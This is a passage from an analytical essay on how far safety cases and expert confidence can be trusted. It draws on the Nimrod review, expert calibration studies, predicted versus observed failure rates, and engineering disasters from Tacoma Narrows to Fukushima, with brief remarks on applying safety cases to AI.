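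Engineers who design fault-tolerant systems use a related idea called assumption coverage, the probability that an assumption behind the design or analysis holds in practice. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that a set of tests was representative, and would have 99 per cent confidence in the result if it was, she can justify only about 94 per cent confidence overall.

### The Nimrod case

The chance of a flaw also depends on why people wrote the safety case. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had recently written a safety case for it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

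The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that a properly prepared case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident (reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

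The people who wrote the safety case already believed its conclusion. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", with overlong documents in obscure language, little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and no attention to the aircraft's age. His earlier review had proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to make their writers look for danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

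Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks the problem extends well beyond one bad document. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and other papers, she criticizes them mainly for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook contrary evidence. She also objects that developers try to justify safety after the design is finished. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, she describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to achieve it.

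Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, answer that some of this criticism rests on the false premise that developers always leave the case until the end. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible danger. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of such bias.

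Leveson has also suggested that a regulator who reads a persuasive case may adopt its authors' way of thinking. Peter Ladkin challenged this in *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. He asked why, if the bias is so serious, it does not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. The question is fair, but those engineers mostly judge designs that closely resemble earlier ones, so they can use a long service record to correct their judgments.

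The usual remedy for mistakes in a safety case is to have someone challenge it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good case must examine why a system might be unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues want outside reviewers whose explicit task is to find flaws. This should help if the reviewers are independent and have enough time. But the flawed Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough.

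### Rethinking safety cases for AI

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how well the traditional safety case suits AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that it is insufficient on its own, because it relies on a fixed specification, stable parts and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. They often have no agreed right answers to test against, so they may have to argue that the model is no worse than what people used before. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when that model changes.

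Lee and colleagues respond with reusable templates for AI arguments and a system that updates the case as new test results and monitoring data arrive. This could help a developer see which claims a change to the model affects. They illustrate the approach with a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design, and maintain it until the system is retired. Most AI proposals focus on release, when a finished model is judged safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, as well as testing prototypes successfully.

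They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues expanded, because it places evidence directly beneath the claim about new types of attack, with no argument connecting the two. They want developers to record how they identified each hazard and what they changed in response, including choices about training data and about whether people can follow the model's reasoning.

This seems right, because a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data has a reason beyond the final tests to expect the system to be safe. But better development records would not provide the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby require for very high confidence and consider infeasible for machine learning.

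## How experts' confidence has compared with what happened

Every safety case contains judgements that no test or calculation can settle, such as whether the list of hazards is complete. For these, an assessor often has to rely on an experienced engineer's opinion. How reliable that opinion is depends on how often equally confident engineers have been right.

In an example with invented numbers, an assessor gives a new design an even chance of meeting its target, and an expert then tells her he is sure that it does. If experts say this about 95 per cent of good designs and 5 per cent of bad ones, her confidence should rise to 95 per cent. If they also say it about 80 per cent of bad designs, her confidence should rise only to 54 per cent, even though the expert sounds just as sure.

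### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when to trust professional intuition. Kahneman had long studied intuitive judgements that went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that experts need immediate and accurate feedback to learn those cues.

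Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Long-range political forecasting does not meet the first condition, and Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

Experts can't tell from how sure they feel whether their judgment is skilled. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein say that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality.

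An engineer judging the risk of a rare failure in a new machine has some regularity to work with, because metal fatigues and batteries overheat according to physical laws, but she lacks feedback. Suppose she approves 30 systems in her career, each runs for ten years, and she expects each to fail no more than once in 10,000 years. If the true rate is ten times higher, she still has a 74 per cent chance of never seeing a failure, in which case she would probably retire believing her judgement had been excellent.

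People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Most professionals are expert in only part of their work. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. An engineer who is excellent at judging whether a weld will hold may be poor at judging whether an unfamiliar system will fail once in 10,000 hours or once in a million hours. Even routine judgements about repairs may be less reliable than people assume. Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments*, point out that operators of autonomous vehicles in extreme environments depend on experts to say whether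 a fix will work, and that earlier researchers had not examined how reliable those estimates are.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition still matter when engineers calculate, because someone has to decide which failures to include in a calculation and whether a test resembles real use. Those decisions rest largely on experience.

### Seven specialists and a test embankment

In 1974 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled earth onto an embankment north of Boston until it failed. Seven recognised specialists predicted how much extra fill this would take. Each gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian recounts them in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (2007).

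The bank failed under 18.7 feet of new fill. The specialists' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, which Christian considers good, especially since failure depends on the bank's total height and not just the new fill. But none of their seven ranges contained 18.7 feet. If each range had an even chance of containing the answer and the errors were independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 trials. The specialists were all judging the same bank, though, so their errors were probably linked, and the seven misses are weaker evidence than seven independent misses would be.

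The specialists also gave minimum and maximum values. Only three of these ranges contained the answer, and many were no wider than the 50 per cent range. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that "minimum" and "maximum" mean almost nothing unless people attach a probability to them. An assessor should probably be just as wary of an engineer's "worst case".

Twenty-six members of the audience also made predictions, with much less time to prepare. Sixteen of their 50 per cent ranges (62 per cent) contained the answer. Christian is not sure why they did better than the specialists. Perhaps they knew they were guessing and made their ranges wider.

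Engineers seldom test their models by making predictions before the event. Van and Barends, in *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, reviewed a set of papers that compared models of ground movement with measurements. In almost all the papers, the engineers had run the model after the event.

### How well 530 experts knew their own limits

One embankment is a very small sample. Structured expert judgement, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, has produced a much larger one. Each panel of experts answers some questions from its field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low value, a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one, and an even chance that it is above the middle one. The truth should therefore fall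 outside her range about one time in ten.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 questions. They compared where the true answers fell with the proportions that the experts had claimed, which were 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent for the four intervals. If pᵢ is the claimed share for an interval, sᵢ is the actual share and n is the number of questions, the mismatch is

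2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

This measure is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom then gives the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

With ten questions, the usual number, an expert can miss several answers and still pass the test. Suppose her ranges miss four answers, two on each side, and the other six split evenly around her middle values. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance about 10 per cent of the time, so she passes at the usual 5 per cent level. With one more miss, she would fail. About three-quarters of the 530 experts would fail at this level.

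*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined 6,761 individual forecasts from the same studies. The true answers clustered at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions, and overconfidence was common while underconfidence was relatively rare.

In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts each answered 16 test questions. The results that Nane and Cooke reproduce imply that about 40 per cent of the true answers fell outside the experts' ranges, four times as many as there should have been. One expert missed once and another missed 12 times.

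The experts also tended to be wrong together. On one question, the true value was at or above the top of the range given by 18 of the 20 experts. An assessor who consulted several of them would have been reassured by their agreement, but they shared a mistake, as separately written programs can share a fault. Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

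Some experts are better than others. To test whether the differences were just luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times per study. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average accuracy should beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

Cooke writes in *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Performance on test questions is a better guide. Researchers gave more weight to experts who had done well on some of the questions, then scored each panel on the rest. Panels weighted this way did better than equally weighted panels in 42 of 49 studies.

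How an assessor combines the answers also matters. For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' middle values averaged 533, but combining their full probability distributions produced a middle value close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging the middle values typically gave an error 1.65 times as large as that of the best method, which combined the distributions and gave more weight to better experts.

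Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, explains that extreme errors are so common in single-number forecasts that adding more experts can make the average worse. When the experts give probability distributions instead, a larger panel helps. A regulator consulting ten engineers should therefore ask each one for a distribution over the failure rate instead of averaging ten single estimates.

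All these test questions have answers that can be found within a reasonable time. Nobody can check a few hundred estimates of "one in a million" in the same way, so the studies do not directly measure how well experts judge very rare failures. But if people's 90 per cent ranges miss the true value far more than 10 per cent of the time, there is little reason to trust them when they claim to be 99.9999 per cent sure.

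### Predicted and observed failure rates

For a few large systems, someone estimated a failure rate and the system then ran for long enough to allow a comparison:

| Estimate | Predicted | Observed | Times worse than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, NASA managers | 1 loss in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 | About 1,500 |
| Space Shuttle, working engineers | About 1 loss in 100 flights | 2 in 135 | 1.5 |
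| US reactor study, 1975 | 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 1,300 to 3,600 | 6 to 15 |
| Boeing 787 battery | 1 smoke event in 10 million flight hours | 2 in under 100,000 | Over 200 |

The physicist Richard Feynman reported both Shuttle estimates in 1986, as a member of the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011.

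Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one loss in 19 flights to one in 560 and includes the engineers' estimate. At that rate, there was a 39 per cent chance of losing at least two Shuttles in 135 flights. At the managers' rate, the chance was about one in a million, so bad luck does not plausibly explain the losses.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA reassessed those flights using what it had since learned and put the risk of disaster at about one in ten per flight. The loss of only one Shuttle in the first 25 flights is consistent with that estimate, since at one in ten there is a 27 per cent chance of losing one or none. NASA put the risk of the last flights at about one in 90, so the overall record combines a very dangerous early Shuttle with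 a much safer later one.

Challenger was lost because hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to prevent this, and some had come back damaged from earlier flights. In one case, gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which tests suggested it would fail, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

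*Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, quotes Feynman calling the damage a warning that the equipment was not working as expected. Surviving it on earlier flights was no guarantee for the next one, he wrote, "unless it is completely understood". Each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable to NASA's managers, misleading them as feedback had misled the typhoid doctor. By the classical 95 per cent bound, 24 safe flights rule out only loss rates above about one in eight.

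The reactor estimate comes from WASH-1400, a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its analysts used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the faults that could cause it. Downer cites two later counts of serious meltdowns. M. V. Ramana put the historical rate at one per 3,000 reactor-years, and Behnam Taebi and colleagues gave the range in the table.

This comparison is much less conclusive than the one for the Shuttle. The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident, including whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one or three. The most lenient count is three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in the roughly 20,000 reactor-years that the world's power plants had accumulated by the end of 2024. At the rate in WASH-1400, the expected number was about one, and the chance of three or more was about 8 per cent.

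The study also covered less than the record does. Its analysts examined two American reactors, both very different from the one at Chernobyl. According to the *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), they did not include earthquakes, one of which set off the Fukushima disaster. These limits partly excuse the analysts, but they do not help anyone who took the figure as the chance of a meltdown from any cause. However, the industry made reactors safer after Three Mile Island, so the long record probably makes the 1975 estimate look more accurate than it was.

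The reactor estimate was therefore probably several times too low, though the record does not prove it. The analysts' confidence in the estimate was harder to defend than the estimate itself. A review group set up by the NRC reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The embankment specialists had also understated their margins of error.

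Downer writes that US authorities did little to prepare for a serious meltdown because they considered one too unlikely. They based evacuation plans on small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the NRC's fallout models extended only 50 miles.

The 787 battery gives a clearer result, although it concerns one component and nobody died. Boeing chose large lithium-ion batteries, and no earlier airliner had relied on them in this way. In January 2013 one caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later another overheated in flight over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. At Boeing's predicted rate, the chance of two such events in 100,000 flight hours was about one in 20,000. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box, so later flights can't be used to test the original estimate.

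### Whether these cases are typical

People remember the Shuttle and the 787 battery because the estimates were so wrong, and they rarely write about equipment that fails as seldom as its makers predicted. These cases therefore show that an official estimate can be wrong by a factor of hundreds, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would require collecting many estimates before the outcomes were known, as Cooke's panels did for less extreme quantities.

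Jetliners are the best evidence that experts' confidence can be justified. Downer found that most modern types have been about as reliable as regulators predicted. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable expert judgment, because engineers working on a new airliner have a familiar design and plenty of feedback from earlier ones.

Boeing and the FAA had a good record with conventional airliners but accepted an estimate for the 787's battery that proved wrong, so general competence does not explain why some estimates were right and others wrong. They had much less experience with large lithium-ion batteries on airliners than with the parts that earlier aircraft had used for decades.

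## Why systems judged well understood have failed

Engineers have been badly wrong about structures and machines they had good reason to think they understood, as well as about unfamiliar technology like the 787's batteries. In the five cases below, they had real evidence for their confidence, but investigators later found a force, a mechanism or a condition of use that the evidence did not cover.

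### Tacoma Narrows: a force missing from the model

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on the "deflection theory" of suspension bridges. The theory accounts for how the heavy cables change shape slightly and take up more of the load as traffic bends the deck, so the deck can be less stiff than older methods required. Designers used it to make decks lighter, shallower and cheaper.

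Moisseiff's deck was 8 feet deep on a main span of 2,800 feet, or 1/350 of the span. The ratio for the Golden Gate Bridge, finished three years earlier, was 1/168. The deck was also narrower for its length than any before it. Three engineers who reviewed the design in 1938 noticed this and wrote that it "should give no concern", according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1*. They had not had time to check the stresses but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff".

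The deck rose and fell in the wind even while workers were building it. On 7 November, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, a band that held one of the main cables to the middle of the deck slipped. The deck began to twist up to 45 degrees each way, and within about an hour most of the main span fell into the water.

In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, federal investigators Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) blamed the collapse on the deck's extreme flexibility. They found, in conclusions reprinted by Griggs (2022), that the bridge could safely resist every static force designers usually considered, including a steady wind. But a twisting deck changes the flow of air around it, and at Tacoma the changed flow pushed in time with the twist and made it larger. Moisseiff's calculations did not include this effect. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Lessons from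 the failure of a great machine* calls it "torsional flutter", although engineers still argue about the details.

Wind destroyed several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but by the 1930s leading designers blamed those failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. J. K. Finch, a Columbia University professor who reviewed the old cases after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, wrote that the problems "had simply been forgotten". The Washington State Department of Transportation reports that engineers who have studied the state's earlier design for the bridge, which had a truss 25 feet deep, think it would still be standing.

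### The Comet: a test that flattered the structure

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew much higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure, and every flight stretched the metal and released it. De Havilland knew this could cause fatigue. The company designed the cabin to withstand two and a half times its working pressure, although the rules required only twice. It pumped a test section up to twice the working pressure. The same section then survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, more than any Comet was likely to go through, before it failed at the corner of a window.

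In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean after about 1,290 flights. Its operator, BOAC, grounded the fleet, made dozens of changes to address every cause engineers could think of, and resumed flights in March. Two weeks later a second Comet broke up after about 900 flights. The two crashes killed 56 people. Investigators at Farnborough then put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst after about 3,000 pressurization cycles, including those from its real flights.

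The official inquiry found metal fatigue, which started where the windows and hatches concentrated the stress. The test section had lasted 14 to 20 times as long as the two lost Comets because it had earlier been through a strength test at twice the working pressure, which no Comet in airline service had undergone. That pressure permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When engineers released it, the surrounding metal sprang back and compressed the stretched part. Each later pressure cycle had to overcome that compression before it could pull the metal apart, so cracks took far longer to form.

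Overloading a structure is a good test of whether it will hold a single normal load. The Comet's makers applied the same reasoning to thousands of repeated loads, but overloading a specimen first can make it survive more of them.

### Aloha 243: a false belief about cracks

Boeing designed the 737 with the Comet's lessons in mind. It fitted the fuselage with "tear straps", metal strips meant to divert a crack so that a small flap of skin would open and release the pressure safely. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes two tests of the design. Boeing drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's planned number of flights, and found no major cracks.

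On 28 April 1988, 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out of the plane, and the pilots landed on Maui. The plane had made 89,680 flights, averaging 24 minutes each, between the Hawaiian islands. That was more flights than Boeing had planned for, but well below the number it had simulated in its fatigue test.

The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains that on early 737s, glue held the overlapping sheets of skin together and was supposed to carry the load from the cabin pressure. The glue was hard to apply properly. Where it failed, moisture corroded the joint and the load passed to the rivets. Small cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes and then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the test fuselage had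 not cracked probably because its glue was good to begin with.

Boeing also left the skin out of a special inspection programme for ageing aircraft because it expected a serious crack to open an obvious flap.

Downer regards the accident as unforeseeable, because the engineers' beliefs were reasonable and the small cracks seemed insignificant until someone knew how to interpret them. The investigators describe clearer warnings. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing stopped using the design in 1972. In 1987 Boeing recommended inspecting all the joints for cracks, but the FAA required this for only one pair, which did not include the joint that failed. Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack in the same joint on another of its 737s. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reported that the NTSB mainly blamed the airline's maintenance,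 although one member, Joseph Nall, dissented and wanted to spread the responsibility across the industry.

Engineers knew that the joints could crack, and a full inspection might have prevented the accident, but they had not understood how quickly small cracks could join and make the straps ineffective. The problem continued even after this was known. *Multiple-site Fatigue Cracking of Fuselage Structure Due to Improper Rivet Installation* (Zakar, 2023) describes a later airliner whose roof also tore because of many small cracks in a joint, though this time the skin did flap open.

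### Ariane 5: a record from another rocket

The guidance software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 in 1996 had a good service record on Ariane 4. The official inquiry, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the software failed when it tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767.

The original engineers had identified seven numbers that might grow too large. They protected four and left three unprotected, because on Ariane 4 those three either could not get that large or had a wide margin. The computer also had little spare capacity, which gave them a reason not to protect all seven. Their analysis was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so one of the unprotected numbers overflowed less than 40 seconds into the flight. The overflow occurred in a calculation that Ariane 5 didn't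 need after lift-off.

A ground test could have exposed the fault in Ariane 5's guidance software. After the accident, investigators ran the software with data from the flight and reproduced the whole failure. The project team had left the guidance units out of its full simulations, partly because it considered them proven. The requirements for the units also omitted the rocket's flight path, so even a perfect check against those requirements would have missed the problem.

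### Fukushima: backups with a shared weakness

A reactor produces heat for days after it shuts down, so it needs power for cooling. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had several grid connections, 13 emergency diesel generators and banks of batteries. Under Japanese safety guidelines, designers did not have to consider a long loss of both grid and generator power, because operators could expect to repair one or the other fairly soon.

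On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and its backup generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high reached reactors 1 to 4, which stood 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled 12 of the 13 generators, most of which were in basements. Two of the 12 stayed dry, but the switchgear connecting them to the reactors flooded. Fuel melted in three reactors. The one generator that still worked prevented the fuel in reactors 5 and 6, which stood on slightly higher ground, from melting too.

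One flood could disable 12 generators at once, so the chance of losing them together was about the same as the chance of a tsunami high enough to flood the site, however reliable each generator was.

In 2008, staff at TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences assumed about 6 metres. Managers doubted the forecast and asked for more study instead of building new defences. A tsunami disabled the plant in 2011, and in 2012 an investigation commission set up by the Japanese parliament called the disaster man-made.

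### Whether such accidents can be avoided

In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that people had overlooked warnings before each of them. He called these accidents "failures of foresight". Fukushima fits his account well, as does Challenger, where NASA's managers grew used to damaged seals. If Turner is right, an organisation can in principle avoid disaster by noticing the warnings and acting on them. This advice is useful once a system is in use, as Tacoma's moving deck shows, but it helps less with an unbuilt design, because there is no behaviour to observe yet.

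Yale sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents were unavoidable. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leak from a blocked filter upset the cooling system, someone had left the backup valves closed, a tag hid the light that would have shown this, and a relief valve stuck. Each fault was minor. Perrow argued that such combinations are inevitable where a system's parts interact in unexpected ways ("complexity") and failures spread too fast for people to intervene ("tight coupling"). He called the results "normal accidents" and concluded that people should not build some kinds of system.

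None of the five failures above is really of this kind, since each had one main flaw. Downer proposed the term "epistemic accident" for accidents that happen because engineers held a well-founded but false belief. A freak combination of small faults would probably never happen twice, but a false belief affects every copy of a design. Two Comets broke up within three months, and Downer thinks other 737s would have failed as Aloha's did if investigators had not found the cause. Engineers also learn more from epistemic accidents, because these expose a mistake in the theory. Downer expects them more often in innovative designs, however careful the designers are, so his account supports changing proven designs slowly.

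The Comet is the best example of an epistemic accident. Aloha fits only partly, because there were earlier warnings. At Tacoma, engineers had once known about the danger and then stopped thinking about it. The Ariane engineers could have found their mistake with a simulation, so it is hard to call that accident unavoidable. Downer's category is real but easy to apply too broadly, since almost any mistaken belief had some evidence behind it.

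Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts challenged Perrow's pessimism by studying "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few disasters. They credited habits like paying attention to small failures and deferring to whoever knows most about the problem.

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, and her co-authors reject both sides. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. It therefore doesn't show that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that the high-reliability researchers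 described organisations with "nearly full knowledge" of their technology. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with over 3,000 waivers for problems that NASA had not completely resolved. The researchers' findings therefore seem not to apply to new designs, because nobody has nearly full knowledge of them.

Leveson and her colleagues object that Perrow put nuclear weapons and airliners among the systems most prone to accidents, although no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Perrow admitted that he might have classified some industries partly by their accident records. He also assumed that engineers make systems safer mainly by adding backups, which add complexity. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the design or limit the damage. Lifeboats, for example, limit the damage without requiring the shipbuilder to predict every way in which a ship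 might sink.

Leveson's method, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Engineers list the conditions that must never arise, such as two aircraft flying too close together, and then design equipment, procedures, management and regulation to prevent them.

Controls that don't depend on understanding how a system fails are a good answer to Perrow and a partial answer to Downer. A power supply that no flood could reach would have protected Fukushima regardless of what people believed about tsunamis. At Tacoma, a rule that closed the bridge whenever the deck moved too far would have kept drivers safe even if nobody understood flutter, though it would not have saved the bridge. But Comet crews had no visible sign of trouble. The only protection would have been to find the cracks or replace the cabin in time, and de Havilland's test had led people to believe there was plenty of time. Such controls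 work against an unknown mechanism only if it produces a danger that somebody has thought to watch for or guard against.

### What a list of disasters can prove

Neither Perrow nor the high-reliability researchers can settle their argument with examples. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right, or whether the fall in crashes over time proves the high-reliability researchers right. Dulac and colleagues want to compare accident rates for a particular activity over the same period.

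We cannot calculate such a rate from the five failures above because, like the Shuttle and the 787 battery, they are known for having gone wrong. They could be five out of 50 equally confident assessments, which would be alarming, or five out of 50,000.

Turner's warnings have the same problem. After a disaster, investigators search the files and find reports of corrosion or strange vibrations. If most safe systems have similar reports, such a report is only weak evidence of danger, and treating every one as an emergency would stop much useful machinery. To know how strongly a warning indicates danger, someone has to search the files of systems that did not fail.

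A list of disasters can also make mistakes look rarer than they are. Other suspension bridges of the 1930s, including the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge in New York and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, moved alarmingly in the wind, and engineers stiffened them before they could fall. Counting only collapses gives one error for that generation of bridges, although the designers of several had underestimated the wind.

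The listed failures show that competent engineers can follow accepted theory, test their work, submit it to other experts and still fail to account for the mechanism that destroys the system. The Tacoma investigators wrote that the agencies behind the bridge were "entirely justified" in trusting its designers. An assessor therefore can't set the chance that a safety argument is flawed to zero just because competent people made it, though she can't estimate that chance from the list.

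### Stretching a design that works

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker looked for a pattern in the failures of the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907) and Tacoma Narrows. In each case engineers had started with a successful type of bridge and gradually made it longer, lighter or more slender. An effect that hardly mattered in the early examples grew with each step until it brought a bridge down. The designers had usually provided the strength their theory called for, but the theory left out that effect.

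Suppose a theory of bridge design leaves out an effect. In this example, with invented numbers, the effect is 1 per cent as large as the loads the theory includes when a bridge spans 500 feet, and that percentage grows with the cube of the span. At 1,000 feet it is 8 per cent, which an ordinary safety margin easily covers. At 2,500 feet it is 125 per cent. Every bridge up to 1,000 feet stands and seems to confirm the theory, although none of them could have revealed the mistake.

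Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote widely about failure, popularized Sibly and Walker's work. He read it as showing that when a type of bridge keeps succeeding, designers come to see the original margins as wasteful, and younger engineers inherit the formulas without the worries of the people who first used them. Downer quotes his warning that even years of successful use do not prove an engineering hypothesis. Moisseiff's case fits this reading closely. Griggs writes that Moisseiff took the deflection theory far beyond anything he or others had done before, and compares him with Theodore Cooper, who lengthened the main span of the Quebec Bridge by 200 feet.

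Othmar Ammann, a leading bridge designer who helped investigate the Tacoma Narrows collapse, wrote that a structure in "new fields of magnitude" brings problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide. Yet his board declared in 1941 that engineers knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span. The two statements are compatible if designers accept a less economical bridge, as they did at Tacoma. The replacement bridge, which has stiff trusses 33 feet deep, opened in 1950 and is still in use.

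Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart. The collapse of several steel box-girder bridges around 1970 fit this pattern. Petroski suggested that 30 years was roughly the time a new generation of engineers needs to take over, and that another failure might be due around 2000. This part of the argument is weak, because four or five hand-picked cases can easily look regular, and adding other well-known collapses, such as that of the Niagara-Clifton Bridge in 1889, breaks the pattern.

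London's Millennium Bridge, an unusually shallow suspension footbridge, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed. When a crowd feels the deck move slightly sideways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further. The design rules dealt mainly with the vertical force of footsteps, although other footbridges had already swayed in the same way and a Japanese team had published a study of one in 1993. Nobody was badly hurt, and engineers cured the swaying with dampers.

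## Approving a design before it is finished

Some mistakes, like the one that made the Millennium Bridge sway, show up only once something is built and in use, so a regulator can't always insist on every answer before construction begins. US law lets a company start building a nuclear reactor while parts of the design are incomplete and some safety questions are open, but it needs a second approval to run the reactor.

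### A permit to build and a licence to run

The first approval is a construction permit, which the NRC can grant for a preliminary design under a regulation called 10 CFR 50.35. In the version that FindLaw reproduces, current in January 2025, the NRC must make four findings:

- The applicant has described the proposed design and identified the major features that protect the public.
- Any missing information can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in a final safety analysis report.
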